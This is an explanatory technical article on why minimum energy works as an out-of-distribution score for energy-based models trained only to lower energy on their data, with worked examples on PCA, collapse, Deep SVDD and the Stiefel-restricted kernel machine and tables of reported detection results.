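# Minimum energy as an out-of-distribution score for models trained only to lower energy on their data

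## What is an energy score, and what does leaving it unnormalised mean?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether an input comes from the same source as a model's training data. It matters because most models give an answer even when the input doesn't. A classifier trained to tell cats from dogs will label a chest X-ray "cat" or "dog", so its users may also want a score that rises when the input is unfamiliar.

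An energy-based model produces such a number by assigning each input an energy, which is low when the input fits what the model has learned and high otherwise. The simplest way to train such a model only lowers the average energy of the training data. This training uses no unfamiliar inputs and never turns energies into probabilities. Researchers nevertheless use the lowest energy an input can reach under a model trained this way to flag data from outside the training distribution. Relying on this score seems surprising at first, because the training never acts directly on the energies of unfamiliar inputs.

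### A score and a threshold

According to *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Combining Existing Post-hoc Methods* (2024), the most common procedure for OOD detection gives each input x a numerical score s(x) and flags x when s(x) is above a threshold τ.

Whoever chooses τ usually has no sample of the unfamiliar inputs that will turn up later. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, choose it so that the detector accepts a high fraction of in-distribution inputs. With 1,000 such inputs and a target of 95%, τ is the 950th smallest score. These inputs should be held out from training. Training lowers the energies of the training inputs in particular, so a threshold set on them would probably be too low and reject too many new inputs from the same source.

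A detector can flag an in-distribution input (a false alarm) or fail to flag an OOD one (a miss). Raising the threshold τ makes false alarms rarer but lets more OOD inputs through, as Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues note in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026). Setting τ on held-out data fixes the false-alarm rate at about 5% but doesn't guarantee any particular miss rate, which depends on the OOD inputs' scores.

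### Energy and minimum energy

LeCun, Chopra and colleagues (2006), in *A Tutorial on Energy-Based Learning*, describe an energy as a measure of compatibility, with small values for things that go well together. Write E(x) for the energy of an input alone. Many models also have a joint energy E(x, z), where z is either a label or a hidden variable, meaning a quantity that the training data do not record. The minimum energy of x is then

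M(x) = min over z of E(x, z).

LeCun and colleagues give a face detector as one example. A function takes a small window of a picture and returns a low number when a face fills the window. In a large picture, the hidden variable z picks out one of K windows, and M(x) is the number for the most face-like window. If M(x) is below the threshold, the picture contains a face, and the minimising z gives the face's position.

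The minimum is per input: x stays fixed while z varies. An example from Dawid and LeCun (2023), in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, makes this easy to see. Suppose that the training data lie on an ellipse in the plane, and that the model has learned its two half-widths, r₁ and r₂. The hidden variable is an angle, and

E(x, z) = (x₁ − r₁ sin z)² + (x₂ − r₂ cos z)².

Minimising over z finds the nearest point of the ellipse, so M(x) is the squared distance from x to the ellipse. Points on the ellipse have minimum energy 0. With r₁ = 2 and r₂ = 1, the point (3, 0) and the centre (0, 0) both have minimum energy 1. If we minimised over x as well, the result would be 0 regardless of which input we wanted to score.

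When the set of possible z is small, a program can try them all. When z is continuous, the program has to search, and LeCun and colleagues caution that the search may miss the true minimum. Missing it can only make the score too high, so a poor search might make a familiar input look out-of-distribution.

Using M(x) as a score also requires more of a model than classification does. A classifier needs only the label with the lowest energy. Suppose one photograph has energies 2 and 5 for its two labels, and another has 102 and 105. The classifier picks the same label with the same margin both times, but the minimum energies differ by 100. LeCun and colleagues say that for detection, training has to produce energies that rise as the image looks less like the target. A model can get the labels right without meeting this requirement.

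### The partition function

The standard way to turn energies into probabilities is the Gibbs formula:

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z, where Z = ∫ exp(−E(x)) dx.

The constant Z, called the partition function, is the integral of exp(−E(x)) over every possible input, or the sum when inputs are discrete, as with digital images. Dividing exp(−E(x)) by Z makes the probabilities add up to one.

The normalising constant Z is hard to compute because it covers every possible input. A 32 by 32 colour image consists of 3,072 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so there are about 10^7398 possible images, too many for any computer to evaluate. Sampling pixels at random does not help much, because nearly all the resulting images are noise. A good model assigns noise high energy, so these images contribute almost nothing to Z. Most of Z comes from a tiny part of the space whose location is not known beforehand.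 Habring, Holler and colleagues point out in *Energy-based models for inverse imaging problems* (2025) that computing the integral is numerically infeasible at the sizes that occur in imaging, though they add that many tasks do not need Z.

Ranking inputs is one of those tasks. Taking logarithms gives

log p(x) = −E(x) − log Z,

and for one trained model Z is the same for every x. The input with the lower energy therefore has the higher probability, whatever Z may be. A detector that uses E(x) and one that uses p(x), each with its threshold at the same 95% point, flag the same inputs.

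Unnormalised energies have no meaningful scale. Adding 7 to every energy, or multiplying them all by ten, doesn't change their ranking, so an energy of 3.2 means nothing by itself. LeCun and colleagues call energies uncalibrated for this reason. Two separately trained models may have different scales, so each needs its own threshold.

For some energies, Z does not exist. One example is the squared distance from a straight line in the plane. The energy is 0 everywhere on the line, so exp(−energy) is 1 there, and because the line is infinitely long, the integral is infinite. No probability density on the plane corresponds to this energy, but it still sensibly ranks points by their distance from the line.

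Even an exact density would not always be the best score. Paplhám and colleagues show that the optimal score is the likelihood ratio p_ood(x) / p_id(x), the density of the OOD inputs divided by that of the in-distribution inputs. If the OOD inputs are spread evenly over the input space, the numerator is constant, and the ratio ranks inputs in the same order as the energy of a perfectly fitted model. Otherwise, the rankings can differ, and an energy score might do badly no matter how well the model fits its own data.

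### Free energy

With a hidden variable or label there is a choice about how to get from E(x, z) to a single number for x. The minimum keeps the best z and ignores the rest. The free energy sums over all of them:

F(x) = −T log Σ exp(−E(x, z)/T),

where the sum runs over z, and T is a positive number called the temperature. This sum is also a kind of partition function, but it covers only the values of z for one input, so with a modest number of labels it is cheap to compute.

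Suppose that z takes K values. The largest term in the sum is exp(−M(x)/T), and none of the K terms exceeds it, so the sum lies between that term and K times that term. Taking −T log of each part reverses the order and gives

M(x) − T log K ≤ F(x) ≤ M(x).

For example, if an input has three labels with energies 1, 3 and 4, the minimum energy is 1. At T = 1, the sum of exp(−E) over the labels is 0.368 + 0.050 + 0.018 = 0.436, so the free energy is −log 0.436 ≈ 0.83. This lies between the bounds of 1 − log 3 ≈ −0.10 and 1. At T = 0.5 the free energy is 0.99, and it approaches the minimum energy as T goes to zero.

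The gap between the two scores varies between inputs, so they can give different answers about which of two inputs is stranger. An input whose three energies are all 1.2 has a higher minimum energy than the input above (1.2 against 1) but a lower free energy (1.2 − log 3 ≈ 0.10 against 0.83), because three labels fit it equally well. Such a reversal is possible only when the minimum energies differ by less than T log K, which at T = 1 is 2.3 for ten labels and 6.9 for a thousand.

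If the model defines a joint density over x and z, the free energy equals −log p(x) up to the factor T and a constant. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) uses the free energy as a surrogate for −log p(x), and Liu and colleagues apply it to ordinary classifiers. The minimum energy over z approximates the free energy, and Dawid and LeCun say it usually replaces the sum or integral in high dimensions because it takes less computation.

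The course notes *Training latent variable Energy-Based Models (EBMs)* define free energy with an average over z inside the logarithm, where the formula above has a sum. This adds T log K to every free energy, so the free energy in the example becomes 1.93, which is above the minimum energy. The change doesn't affect the ranking of inputs as long as K is fixed. If z is continuous, an integral replaces the sum, and the free energy can be above or below the minimum energy.

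### Training with and without log Z

For training inputs x₁, …, xₙ, the average-energy loss is

L_avg = (1/n) Σ E(xᵢ),

with M(xᵢ) in place of E(xᵢ) if the model has a hidden variable. Maximum likelihood training, which makes the training data as probable as possible, minimises

L_lik = (1/n) Σ E(xᵢ) + log Z.

The only difference is log Z. Dropping this term did not affect the ranking of inputs, because Z is the same for every input. It matters here because Z changes with the model's parameters, as Song and Kingma (2021) stress in *How to Train Your Energy-Based Models*.

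They also derive that the gradient of the extra term, log Z, is minus the average gradient of the energy over samples from the model. A training step on L_lik therefore lowers the energy of the data and raises the energy of inputs that currently have high probability under the model. A step on L_avg only lowers the energy of the data.

A one-dimensional example shows how much leaving out log Z can matter. Let the data have mean 0 and variance v, and let the energy be E(x) = x²/(2s²), where the width s is the parameter to learn. The average energy is v/(2s²), which shrinks towards zero as s grows. Minimising L_avg therefore widens the curve without limit, and the energy of every input approaches zero, a failure known as collapse. In the likelihood loss, log Z equals log s plus a constant, so the loss is v/(2s²) + log s plus a constant, which is minimised at the correct value, s² = v. If s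 is fixed and the centre of the curve is learned instead, moving the centre does not change Z, so both losses are minimised at the mean of the data. Average-energy training therefore seems to work without log Z only if something else in the model prevents collapse.

Including log Z in training requires random samples. Drawing them from the energy model itself usually takes Markov chain Monte Carlo, which moves an input through many small random steps. Senetaire, Jeha and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Energy-Based Models by Self-normalising the Likelihood*, observe that the chains have to be very long and that cutting them short biases the gradient. Their own method avoids the chains by learning log Z as an extra parameter, but it still evaluates the energy on random draws from another distribution, whereas average-energy training evaluates it only on training data.

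"Unnormalised" can thus mean two things. One can train a model by approximate maximum likelihood and then use its energies as scores without computing Z. Average-energy training, by contrast, does not involve Z in either training or scoring, and the score's success is hard to explain in this second case.

### Measuring a detector

The usual summary of a score is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. That curve plots the share of OOD inputs flagged against the share of in-distribution inputs flagged as the threshold varies. As Paplhám and colleagues note, the area under it equals the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random in-distribution one, with ties counted as half.

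With few inputs, you can calculate it by hand. Suppose three in-distribution inputs have minimum energies of 1, 2 and 5, and three OOD inputs have 3, 4 and 8. Matching each in-distribution input with each OOD input gives nine pairs, and a pair gets a 1 if the OOD energy is higher.

| OOD energy | against 1 | against 2 | against 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

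Seven of the nine pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. A perfect score has an AUROC of 1, and a random one has 0.5. A value below 0.5 means the OOD inputs tend to have lower energies than the familiar ones, so a detector that flags high energies does worse than chance.

AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a detector in use has only one. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs. With only three in-distribution inputs, accepting at least 95% means accepting all three, so the threshold is 5. The detector then also accepts the OOD inputs at 3 and 4, so FPR95 is 2/3.

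An AUROC can look excellent even when the FPR95 is fairly poor. In *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) tested a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, against cropped images from another collection. The score was the classifier's highest class probability, not an energy. The AUROC was 0.953, but 34.7% of the unfamiliar images were accepted at the 95% threshold. Their improved score raised the AUROC only to 0.991 but cut the share of unfamiliar images accepted to 4.3%.

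The definition of FPR95 varies between papers. Liang and colleagues use the one above. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) and *What Information Matters?* (2026) instead report the share of in-distribution inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of the OOD ones. In the six-energy example above, catching all three OOD inputs means flagging every energy of 3 or more, which includes one of the three in-distribution inputs. FPR95 is therefore 1/3 under this definition, compared with 2/3 under the first.

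Neither AUROC nor FPR95 depends on how common OOD inputs are, even though the share of correct alarms does. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are OOD, a detector that catches 80 of them and accepts 95% of the rest also raises 495 false alarms. Only about 14% of its alarms are then correct.

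## Why would lowering energy only on training data leave other inputs with higher energy?

In general, it wouldn't. The loss is the average energy of the training data, so the energy of other inputs doesn't affect it. If energies are squared distances, they can't be negative, so a model that gives every input an energy of 0 has the lowest possible loss. Ranzato, Boureau and colleagues note in *A Unified Energy-Based Framework for Unsupervised Learning* that nothing prevents the energy surface from becoming flat unless the energy function has a special form.

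The widening curve in the earlier example was one case of this collapse. Neural networks can collapse in two opposite ways, by copying the input or by ignoring it. An autoencoder is a network that turns an input into a code and then rebuilds the input from the code, with the squared reconstruction error as its energy. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020) note in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* that if nothing restricts the network, copying the input straight to the output is an optimal solution. A joint-embedding model instead turns two related inputs, such as two crops of one photograph, into lists of features, and its energy is the distance between the lists. It can collapse by ignoring its inputs. Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki (2026) prove in *Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* that an encoder with the same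 output for every input is a global minimum of the loss if training includes neither counterexamples nor a further penalty, because identical outputs make every term of the loss zero and no term can be negative. Both kinds of collapse make all energies equal.

*From Machine Learning to Autonomous Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) describes ordinary prediction as an exception. Its energy is the distance between a target y and a network's prediction from x. For a given x the prediction is a single point, so only one y can have zero energy. This doesn't help to flag an unfamiliar x, because the minimum energy over y is 0 for every x.

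Any separation between familiar and unfamiliar inputs therefore has to come from limits on the energy functions that training can choose.

### Limits that prevent a flat surface

The simplest limit is on the size of the weights. For example, a model with inputs x in the plane could have the energy E(x) = (w · x)², where w is a vector of two weights. Without a limit, training shrinks w to zero, and the energy is zero everywhere. If w must have length 1, training can only rotate it. The average of (w · x)² over a circle of radius r around the origin is r²/2 whichever way w points, so a rotation that lowers the energy where the data lie must raise it somewhere else on the circle, even though the loss has no term for other inputs.

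The one-class support vector machine, a classical detector that separates the data from the origin with a plane, needs a similar limit. Multiplying its weights and offset by ten leaves the plane unchanged, so it maximises the offset divided by the length of the weight vector. Ruff and colleagues describe this length as a normaliser. A model with several weight vectors usually needs them to have length 1 and be at right angles to each other (orthonormal). If only their lengths were fixed, they could all end up pointing in the same direction.

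A constraint of this kind forces some energies to rise, but inputs unlike the training data can still have low energy. This happens in the Hopfield network, an early model of memory. Its inputs are patterns of +1s and −1s, and its energy is −Σ wᵢⱼyᵢyⱼ, summed over all ordered pairs of different units. For any weights, the energies of all possible patterns sum to zero. Storing a pattern adds yᵢyⱼ to each weight, which lowers that pattern's energy. With three units and the single stored pattern (1, 1, 1), every weight is 1. The stored pattern has energy −6, but so does (−1, −1, −1), which differs from it in every unit. The other six patterns have energy 2. Dawid and LeCun call such accidental low points spurious minima and attribute them partly to the lack of a term that raises other energies.

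A second approach restricts the hidden variable, or code, instead of the weights. If the code can carry only a little information, and training uses all of it to describe the training data, little is left to describe other inputs. Ranzato and colleagues tested several versions on 10,000 points along a spiral in the plane, where one can draw the whole energy surface. Every model in the following comparison was trained only to lower the average energy of the training data.

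The most common restriction is a bottleneck, a code with fewer numbers than the input. An autoencoder with one code unit gave low energy along a curve that fitted the spiral only slightly better than a straight line would. With two code units, the energy surface was flat, because two numbers are enough to reproduce any point in the plane. An autoencoder with 20 units in its only hidden layer also collapsed.

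The code can also be discrete. In k-means clustering, the code picks one of K prototype points, and the minimum energy is the squared distance to the nearest prototype. Only the prototypes have zero energy, so the energy surface cannot be flat. With 20 prototypes, the surface was bumpy, but low on the spiral and high elsewhere. Ranzato and colleagues add that k-means has trouble giving low energy to large areas in high dimensions. Familiar inputs that fall between prototypes would cause false alarms.

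Sparsity is a softer restriction, since a sparse code may have many units as long as most of them are zero for any one input. A sparse model with 20 code units gave low energy along the spiral and higher energy around it, whereas the ordinary autoencoder of the same width had collapsed. Each unit carried about 0.14 bits of information on average, so the 20 together carried at most about 2.8 bits, less than the 4.3 bits needed to pick one of 20 prototypes.

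Finally, training can add a penalty that grows with the volume of low-energy space, meaning the size of the set of inputs whose energy is below some level. Sparse coding does this indirectly. Its minimum energy is

M(x) = min over z of ‖x − Wz‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in the code and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The model may be able to rebuild any input exactly, but an input that needs a large code still gets a high energy. The penalty has a loophole, however. Doubling W and halving z gives the same reconstruction at half the penalty, and repeating this makes the penalty vanish. The columns of W therefore need a limit on their length as well.

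For joint-embedding models, the usual penalty acts on the features. Dawid and LeCun describe a version that penalises any feature whose variance over a batch of inputs falls below a threshold, and also penalises correlations between features. A constant encoder's features have zero variance, so it no longer minimises the loss.

### LeCun's division

In lecture slides, LeCun (2013) listed seven strategies for shaping an energy function. In the 2022 version, he sorted them into contrastive methods, which raise the energy of other inputs during training, and regularised or architectural methods, which limit the information in the code.

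| Group | How other inputs end up with higher energy | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | Training raises the energy everywhere else | Maximum likelihood |
| Contrastive | Training raises the energy at chosen points | Contrastive divergence, noise-contrastive estimation |
| Contrastive | Training maps corrupted inputs back to clean ones | Denoising and masked autoencoders |
| Architectural | The form of the model bounds the low-energy volume | Principal components, k-means, Gaussian mixtures, normalising flows |
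| Regularised | A penalty measures the low-energy volume | Sparse coding, variational autoencoders |
| Regularised | The reconstruction changes as little as possible when the input changes | Contracting autoencoders |
| Regularised | The energy has a small slope and high curvature at the data | Score matching |

Maximum likelihood counts as contrastive here because its log Z term raises the energy of samples from the model. People normally fit Gaussian mixtures and normalising flows (networks that reshape a simple distribution into a complicated one by invertible steps) by maximum likelihood too. These models still count as architectural because their densities integrate to one by construction, so training never has to estimate Z.

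The division does not cover every method in current use. *A Lightweight Library for Energy-Based Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) adds a separate family that trains one encoder to match the output of a second. The second encoder receives no gradient and may be a slowly updated average of the first. Giakoumoglou and colleagues show that if the first encoder converges to a collapsed state, the averaged copy does too, so the copy cannot guarantee that collapse won't happen. Their proof assumes convergence and simplifies the interaction between the two encoders, and it does not rule out that the copy helps earlier in training.

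Average-energy training has no contrastive step, so it has to rely on the architectural and regularised rows of the table.

### The linear case

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which data vary most. It is also an energy model trained only to lower the average energy of its data, and it is simple enough to show exactly which inputs the minimum energy can detect as out-of-distribution.

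Let the training data have D dimensions, mean zero and covariance Σ. Choose k orthonormal directions and make them the columns of a matrix U. The hidden variable z holds k coordinates, and the energy is the squared error in rebuilding x from them:

E(x, z) = ‖x − Uz‖² = ‖z − Uᵀx‖² + ‖x‖² − ‖Uᵀx‖².

Only the term ‖z − Uᵀx‖² depends on z, and it is zero when z = Uᵀx. Writing P = UUᵀ for the projection onto the chosen directions, the minimum energy is

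M(x) = ‖x‖² − ‖Uᵀx‖² = ‖(I − P)x‖².

This is the squared length of the part of x that lies outside the chosen directions. To average it over the training data, note that it equals tr((I − P)xxᵀ), where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and that the average of xxᵀ is Σ. Hence

mean of M on training data = tr((I − P)Σ) = tr(Σ) − tr(PΣ).

The total variance tr(Σ) does not depend on the model, so minimising the average energy means maximising tr(PΣ), the variance along the chosen directions. The solution is the k directions of largest variance. The remaining average energy is the sum of the D − k smallest variances.

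Orthonormal columns are only a convenience in this version. Because z can take any value, M(x) is the squared distance to the subspace that the columns span, whatever their lengths. Keeping k smaller than D prevents collapse. This fits with a result Ruff and colleagues cite, that an autoencoder with linear layers and a bottleneck finds the same subspace as PCA.

The earlier argument about the circle also applies to spheres. Over a sphere of radius r, the average of M(x) is r²(D − k)/D for every choice of the k directions, so training can change which parts of the sphere have low energy but can't reduce the average.

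Now take unfamiliar data with mean δ and covariance Σ′. The average of xxᵀ is Σ′ + δδᵀ, so

mean of M on unfamiliar data = tr((I − P)Σ′) + ‖(I − P)δ‖².

A shift in the mean or a change in the covariance matters only to the extent that it falls outside the chosen directions.

Suppose the training data lie in the plane, with variance 4 in a wide direction, variance 0.25 in a narrow one and no correlation between them. With k = 1, training fits the wide direction, and M(x) is the squared coordinate along the narrow one. The table gives average minimum energies, including for k = 0, where the model has no hidden variable and M(x) is the squared distance from the mean.

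| Data | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 4.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Shifted by 2 in the narrow direction | 8.25 | 4.25 | 0 |
| Shifted by 2 in the wide direction | 8.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Shifted by 100 in the wide direction | 10,004.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| The two variances exchanged | 4.25 | 4 | 0 |
| Narrow variance reduced to 0.04 | 4.04 | 0.04 | 0 |

With k = 1, the shift of 2 in the narrow direction multiplies the average energy by 17. If the data are normally distributed, the AUROC is about 0.995 and the FPR95 is about 2%. A shift in the wide direction does not change the energy, even at 100, which is 50 standard deviations. The point (100, 0) has energy 0, lower than almost every training input. The low-energy strip around the chosen line is infinitely long, so PCA, which LeCun counts among the models that bound the low-energy volume, bounds it only within a region of finite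 size.

Reducing the narrow variance to 0.04 makes the unfamiliar data fit better than the training data. For normally distributed data, the AUROC is then about 0.24, well below chance. Any data with the same mean and covariance as the training data, such as samples from a Gaussian fitted to them, also have the same average energy.

With k = 2, every input has energy zero, so all pairs tie and the AUROC is 0.5. With k = 0, large shifts are visible in every direction, but an ordinary training input two standard deviations out along the wide direction already has energy 16. This makes it hard to notice a shift along the narrow direction that raises the average energy from 4.25 to 8.25. A good choice of k leaves out only the directions in which familiar inputs vary a lot.

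In this example, a model with k = 1 has to learn one regularity in the training data, that the narrow coordinate stays close to zero. The minimum energy measures how badly an input violates that regularity. The wide coordinate also rarely falls outside the range from −4 to 4, but learning this would not lower the loss, and the score does not reflect it. The score therefore detects only violations of the regularities that the limit on the model makes it learn.

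### What carries over to deep networks

Some of the algebra carries over exactly when x is replaced with features φ(x) from a neural network and U stays orthonormal, as in *Unsupervised Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection using Stiefel-Restricted Kernel Machine* (Tonin, Patrinos and colleagues, 2021). Minimising over the hidden variable again gives ‖(I − P)φ(x)‖², and its average on the training data is tr((I − P)C), where C is the covariance of the features. The results for the plane also hold if "direction" means a direction in feature space.

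Training also changes the features, however, so collapse is still possible. If φ(x) is zero for every input, the energy is zero everywhere, even with an orthonormal U. Tonin and colleagues add a term for the error in rebuilding the original input from the projected features. Constant features cannot make this error small on varied data. Deep SVDD, which lowers the average squared distance between features and a centre, can collapse in the same way. Ruff and colleagues list several remedies, including freezing the features, restricting the architecture and penalising features that vary too little.

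A bottleneck guarantees much less in a deep network than in PCA. A linear model with one hidden number can give zero energy only to a straight line, but a nonlinear one can give zero energy to a curve. For example, the curve could zigzag across a square in rows 0.02 apart. Every point of the square would then be within 0.01 of the curve, so the model could give the whole square a minimum energy of at most 0.0001. Its average energy on data from a spiral in the square would also be at most 0.0001, so its loss would be almost the same as that of a model that fit the spiral exactly.

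Real networks probably rarely learn such zigzags, because gradient training of a network of limited size tends to produce smoother functions. In the spiral experiment, the learned curve was instead too simple for the data. But this tendency doesn't provide the guarantee that k < D gives in the linear case. Ranzato and colleagues also warn against reading too much into a two-dimensional problem.

For images, the usual argument starts from what Ruff and colleagues call the manifold assumption, that the data lie close to a surface of much lower dimension than the input space. Even if this is true, the score works only if the network's low-energy region follows that surface between the training points without extending far beyond it, and if unfamiliar inputs lie outside that region. A low training loss guarantees neither condition, and autoencoders do sometimes reconstruct outliers well. Deep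 networks may meet both conditions often enough to be useful, but this is a conjecture that only tests on unfamiliar data can support.

Penalties against collapse do not guarantee that other inputs have higher energy either. Giakoumoglou and colleagues distinguish a constant encoder from dimensional collapse, in which the features still vary but only in a few directions. In their small-scale tests, adding an explicit penalty to a contrastive model raised its classification accuracy from 51.6% to 55.0%. That is evidence of better features, but accuracy on familiar classes is weak evidence about the energies of unfamiliar inputs. An unfamiliar input that differs from the training data only in a property the features leave out gets the same features as a familiar input, and so the same value for any energy computed from them.

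## Which models are trained this way, and how well do their scores detect unfamiliar inputs?

Four families of deep models are trained in a way close to lowering average energy on the data. One-class models and a restricted kernel machine match this almost exactly and use no class labels. Predictive coding networks minimise a suitable energy, but those in the tests below were also trained with labels. Joint-embedding predictive models need an extra mechanism to prevent collapse. In two of the families, a related score sometimes detected unfamiliar inputs better than the energy lowered in training.

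### Distance to a fixed centre

Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep One-Class Classification*, introduced Deep SVDD (deep support vector data description), which has the simplest energy of the four. A network φ turns an input into a list of features, and the energy is the squared distance from these features to a fixed point c:

E(x) = ‖φ(x) − c‖².

Training lowers the average of E over the training data, with a small penalty on the size of the weights. The model has no hidden variable to minimise over at test time, so the minimum energy is E(x) itself. The model is the k = 0 case of the PCA example, with learned features in place of x.

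According to *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2019), the original method starts by training an autoencoder and keeping its encoder as φ. It then sets c to the mean feature of the training data and keeps c fixed for the rest of training. The detector fails if φ also maps unfamiliar inputs close to c.

To prevent this, Ruff and colleagues recommend choosing a fixed centre that differs from the network's output when all its weights are zero, and avoiding bias terms (constants added to a unit's input) and bounded activation functions. A network with one input and one feature, φ(x) = wx + b, trained on the inputs 0.9 and 1.1, illustrates the reason for each rule.

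If the centre c is free, training can set the weight w, the bias b and c to zero, which gives every input zero energy. If c is fixed at 1 but the network has a bias, w = 0 and b = 1 give the same result. Without the bias, the best w is about 0.99. The training inputs then have energies of about 0.01, while the input 0 has energy 1 and the input 5 has energy 15.6.

Now suppose the linear output is replaced by a sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. As w grows, the output approaches 1 for every positive input. At w = 10, the input 5 has a lower energy than either training input. In a larger network, a saturated unit like this has almost the same output for most inputs, so it can act as a bias for the next layer.

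The rules don't guarantee much. In a network of linear layers and ReLUs (units that set negative values to zero) with no biases, an all-black image has all-zero features, so its energy is ‖c‖² whatever the weights. This prevents the energy from being zero everywhere, but the network could still map all ordinary photographs, familiar or not, close to c.

Chong, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification*, found that the standard model still collapsed to a single point at learning rates of 0.01 and 0.1, even with the rules in place. They tried two regularisers that allow biases again. One adds a layer trained to predict random yes-or-no labels, redrawn at every step, which should keep the features from bunching together along any one direction. The other is a variance penalty like the one for joint-embedding models in the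 previous section, with a threshold that falls during training.

The models started from a pretrained image network, ResNet-18. In one test, each model was trained on a single CIFAR-10 class, and the other nine classes were the unfamiliar inputs. In the second test, the model was trained on all ten classes, and the unfamiliar inputs were photographs with random strokes drawn over them. The table gives AUROCs.

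| Model | Unseen classes | Drawn strokes |
|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD without biases | 0.679 | 0.857 |
| Deep SVDD with biases | 0.677 | 0.851 |
| With biases and random labels | 0.686 | 0.913 |
| With biases and variance penalty | 0.676 | 0.860 |
| One-class support vector machine on frozen features | 0.753 | 0.667 |
| Classifier of geometric transformations | 0.872 | 0.737 |

Allowing biases made almost no difference. The models in the table used a low learning rate, at which training was more stable, so their starting features and short training may have protected them more than the architecture did. Training the features did not always help, since the same network's frozen features gave a better detector on unseen classes.

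Random labels gave the highest AUROC on drawn strokes, although the standard model's result varied by about 0.07 between runs. The variance penalty was less consistent. With thicker strokes on VOC2012 photographs, it reached 0.808, against 0.702 for the standard model, but on WikiArt paintings it reached 0.785, against 0.840.

These figures are probably somewhat optimistic for average-energy training. Chong and colleagues kept the version of each model that did best on a validation set containing anomalies, so they used examples of unfamiliar inputs to choose when to stop training. At the high learning rates, the reported results come from the best model before the collapse. Even so, the standard model's AUROC on VOC2012 photographs cut into 64 shuffled blocks fell from 0.761 to 0.580 as the learning rate rose from 0.001 to 0.1. This comparison used a variant of Deep SVDD that penalises the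 squared radius of a sphere and any inputs outside it.

*On Uniformly Scaling Flows* (2025) objects that the architectural rules limit what the network can learn, and proposes normalising flows instead. A flow is invertible, so two different inputs can't have the same features. If the flow's simple distribution is a Gaussian with mean c and variance ½ in each direction, the likelihood loss is, up to a constant,

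mean of ‖φ(x) − c‖² − mean of log |det J(x)|,

where |det J(x)| is the factor by which φ stretches volume near x. Moving all features halfway to c divides the average energy by four but adds d log 2 to the loss, where d is the number of features. The second term does the work of log Z, and the method is no longer average-energy training.

Other remedies also change the training. *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists methods that add a reconstruction or regularisation term and methods that generate artificial anomalies near the data. Its own method learns the centre along with the network and pushes a few labelled anomalies beyond a margin around the familiar inputs. *Interpretable Multi-Hypersphere Deep Anomaly Detection for Open-set Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) gives each known class its own sphere and keeps members of the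 other classes outside it. Both 2026 methods raise energies during training, so little can be concluded from their results about average-energy training.

The original Deep SVDD is trained almost solely to lower energy on its data. Its loss is the average energy plus a weight penalty, and it needs labels only to collect training inputs of one kind. However, it detects unseen CIFAR-10 classes poorly, with an AUROC of 0.68.

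### Orthonormal weights and a reconstruction loss

The Stiefel-restricted kernel machine adds a hidden variable. (The Stiefel manifold is the set of matrices with orthonormal columns.) Its minimum energy combines the projection error from the previous section with the error in rebuilding the input:

M(x) = ‖(I − P)φ(x)‖² + λ‖x − ψ(Pφ(x))‖².

Here φ is the encoder, P projects its features onto the chosen directions, and the decoder ψ turns the projected features back into an input. For images, Tonin and colleagues used 50 features, 10 directions and λ = 100. The hidden variable affects only the projection term, and its best value has the same formula as in PCA, so scoring an input requires no search.

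Training lowers the average of the full energy M, but a detector can also use the projection error or the reconstruction error alone. Tonin and colleagues also define a score from the term 2φ(x)ᵀUh, where h is the hidden variable. At the best h, this term equals twice the squared length of the features' projection onto the chosen directions.

They trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, and tested on four other collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), dSprites (simple shapes), SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-10 (photographs of animals and vehicles). They compared their scores with the free energy of a classifier trained on the clothing labels, the reconstruction error of a variational autoencoder (an autoencoder with random codes), and PCA on the raw pixels. Each cell gives the AUROC, then the FPR95.

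| Test images | Full energy | Projection error | Classifier free energy | Variational autoencoder | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.694, 75.7% | 0.997, 0.4% | 0.781, 76.0% | 0.994, 2.7% | 0.732, 100.0% |
| dSprites | 0.116, 99.2% | 0.992, 2.7% | 0.637, 96.2% | 0.858, 69.4% | 0.828, 99.8% |
| SVHN | 0.996, 1.3% | 0.956, 28.6% | 0.940, 29.1% | 0.946, 27.4% | 0.514, 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.998, 0.3% | 0.977, 13.4% | 0.906, 47.0% | 0.986, 6.5% | 0.679, 65.8% |

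The full energy works very well on photographs but fails on simple shapes, with an AUROC of 0.116 on dSprites, far below chance. The reconstruction term dominates the full energy, and autoencoders can often rebuild simple images they have never seen.

Tonin and colleagues conclude that the projection error suits unfamiliar data close to the training distribution, while the full energy suits data further away. This is hard to apply because people choosing a score usually don't know what the unfamiliar data will look like. As a single score for all four collections, the projection error would be the safer choice. It beats the classifier's free energy on each of them without using labels, although it still accepts more than a quarter of the house numbers as familiar.

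The projection error also does much better than PCA, which measures the same kind of distance on raw pixels. Most of the gain seems to come from the learned features, though PCA also kept a different number of directions.

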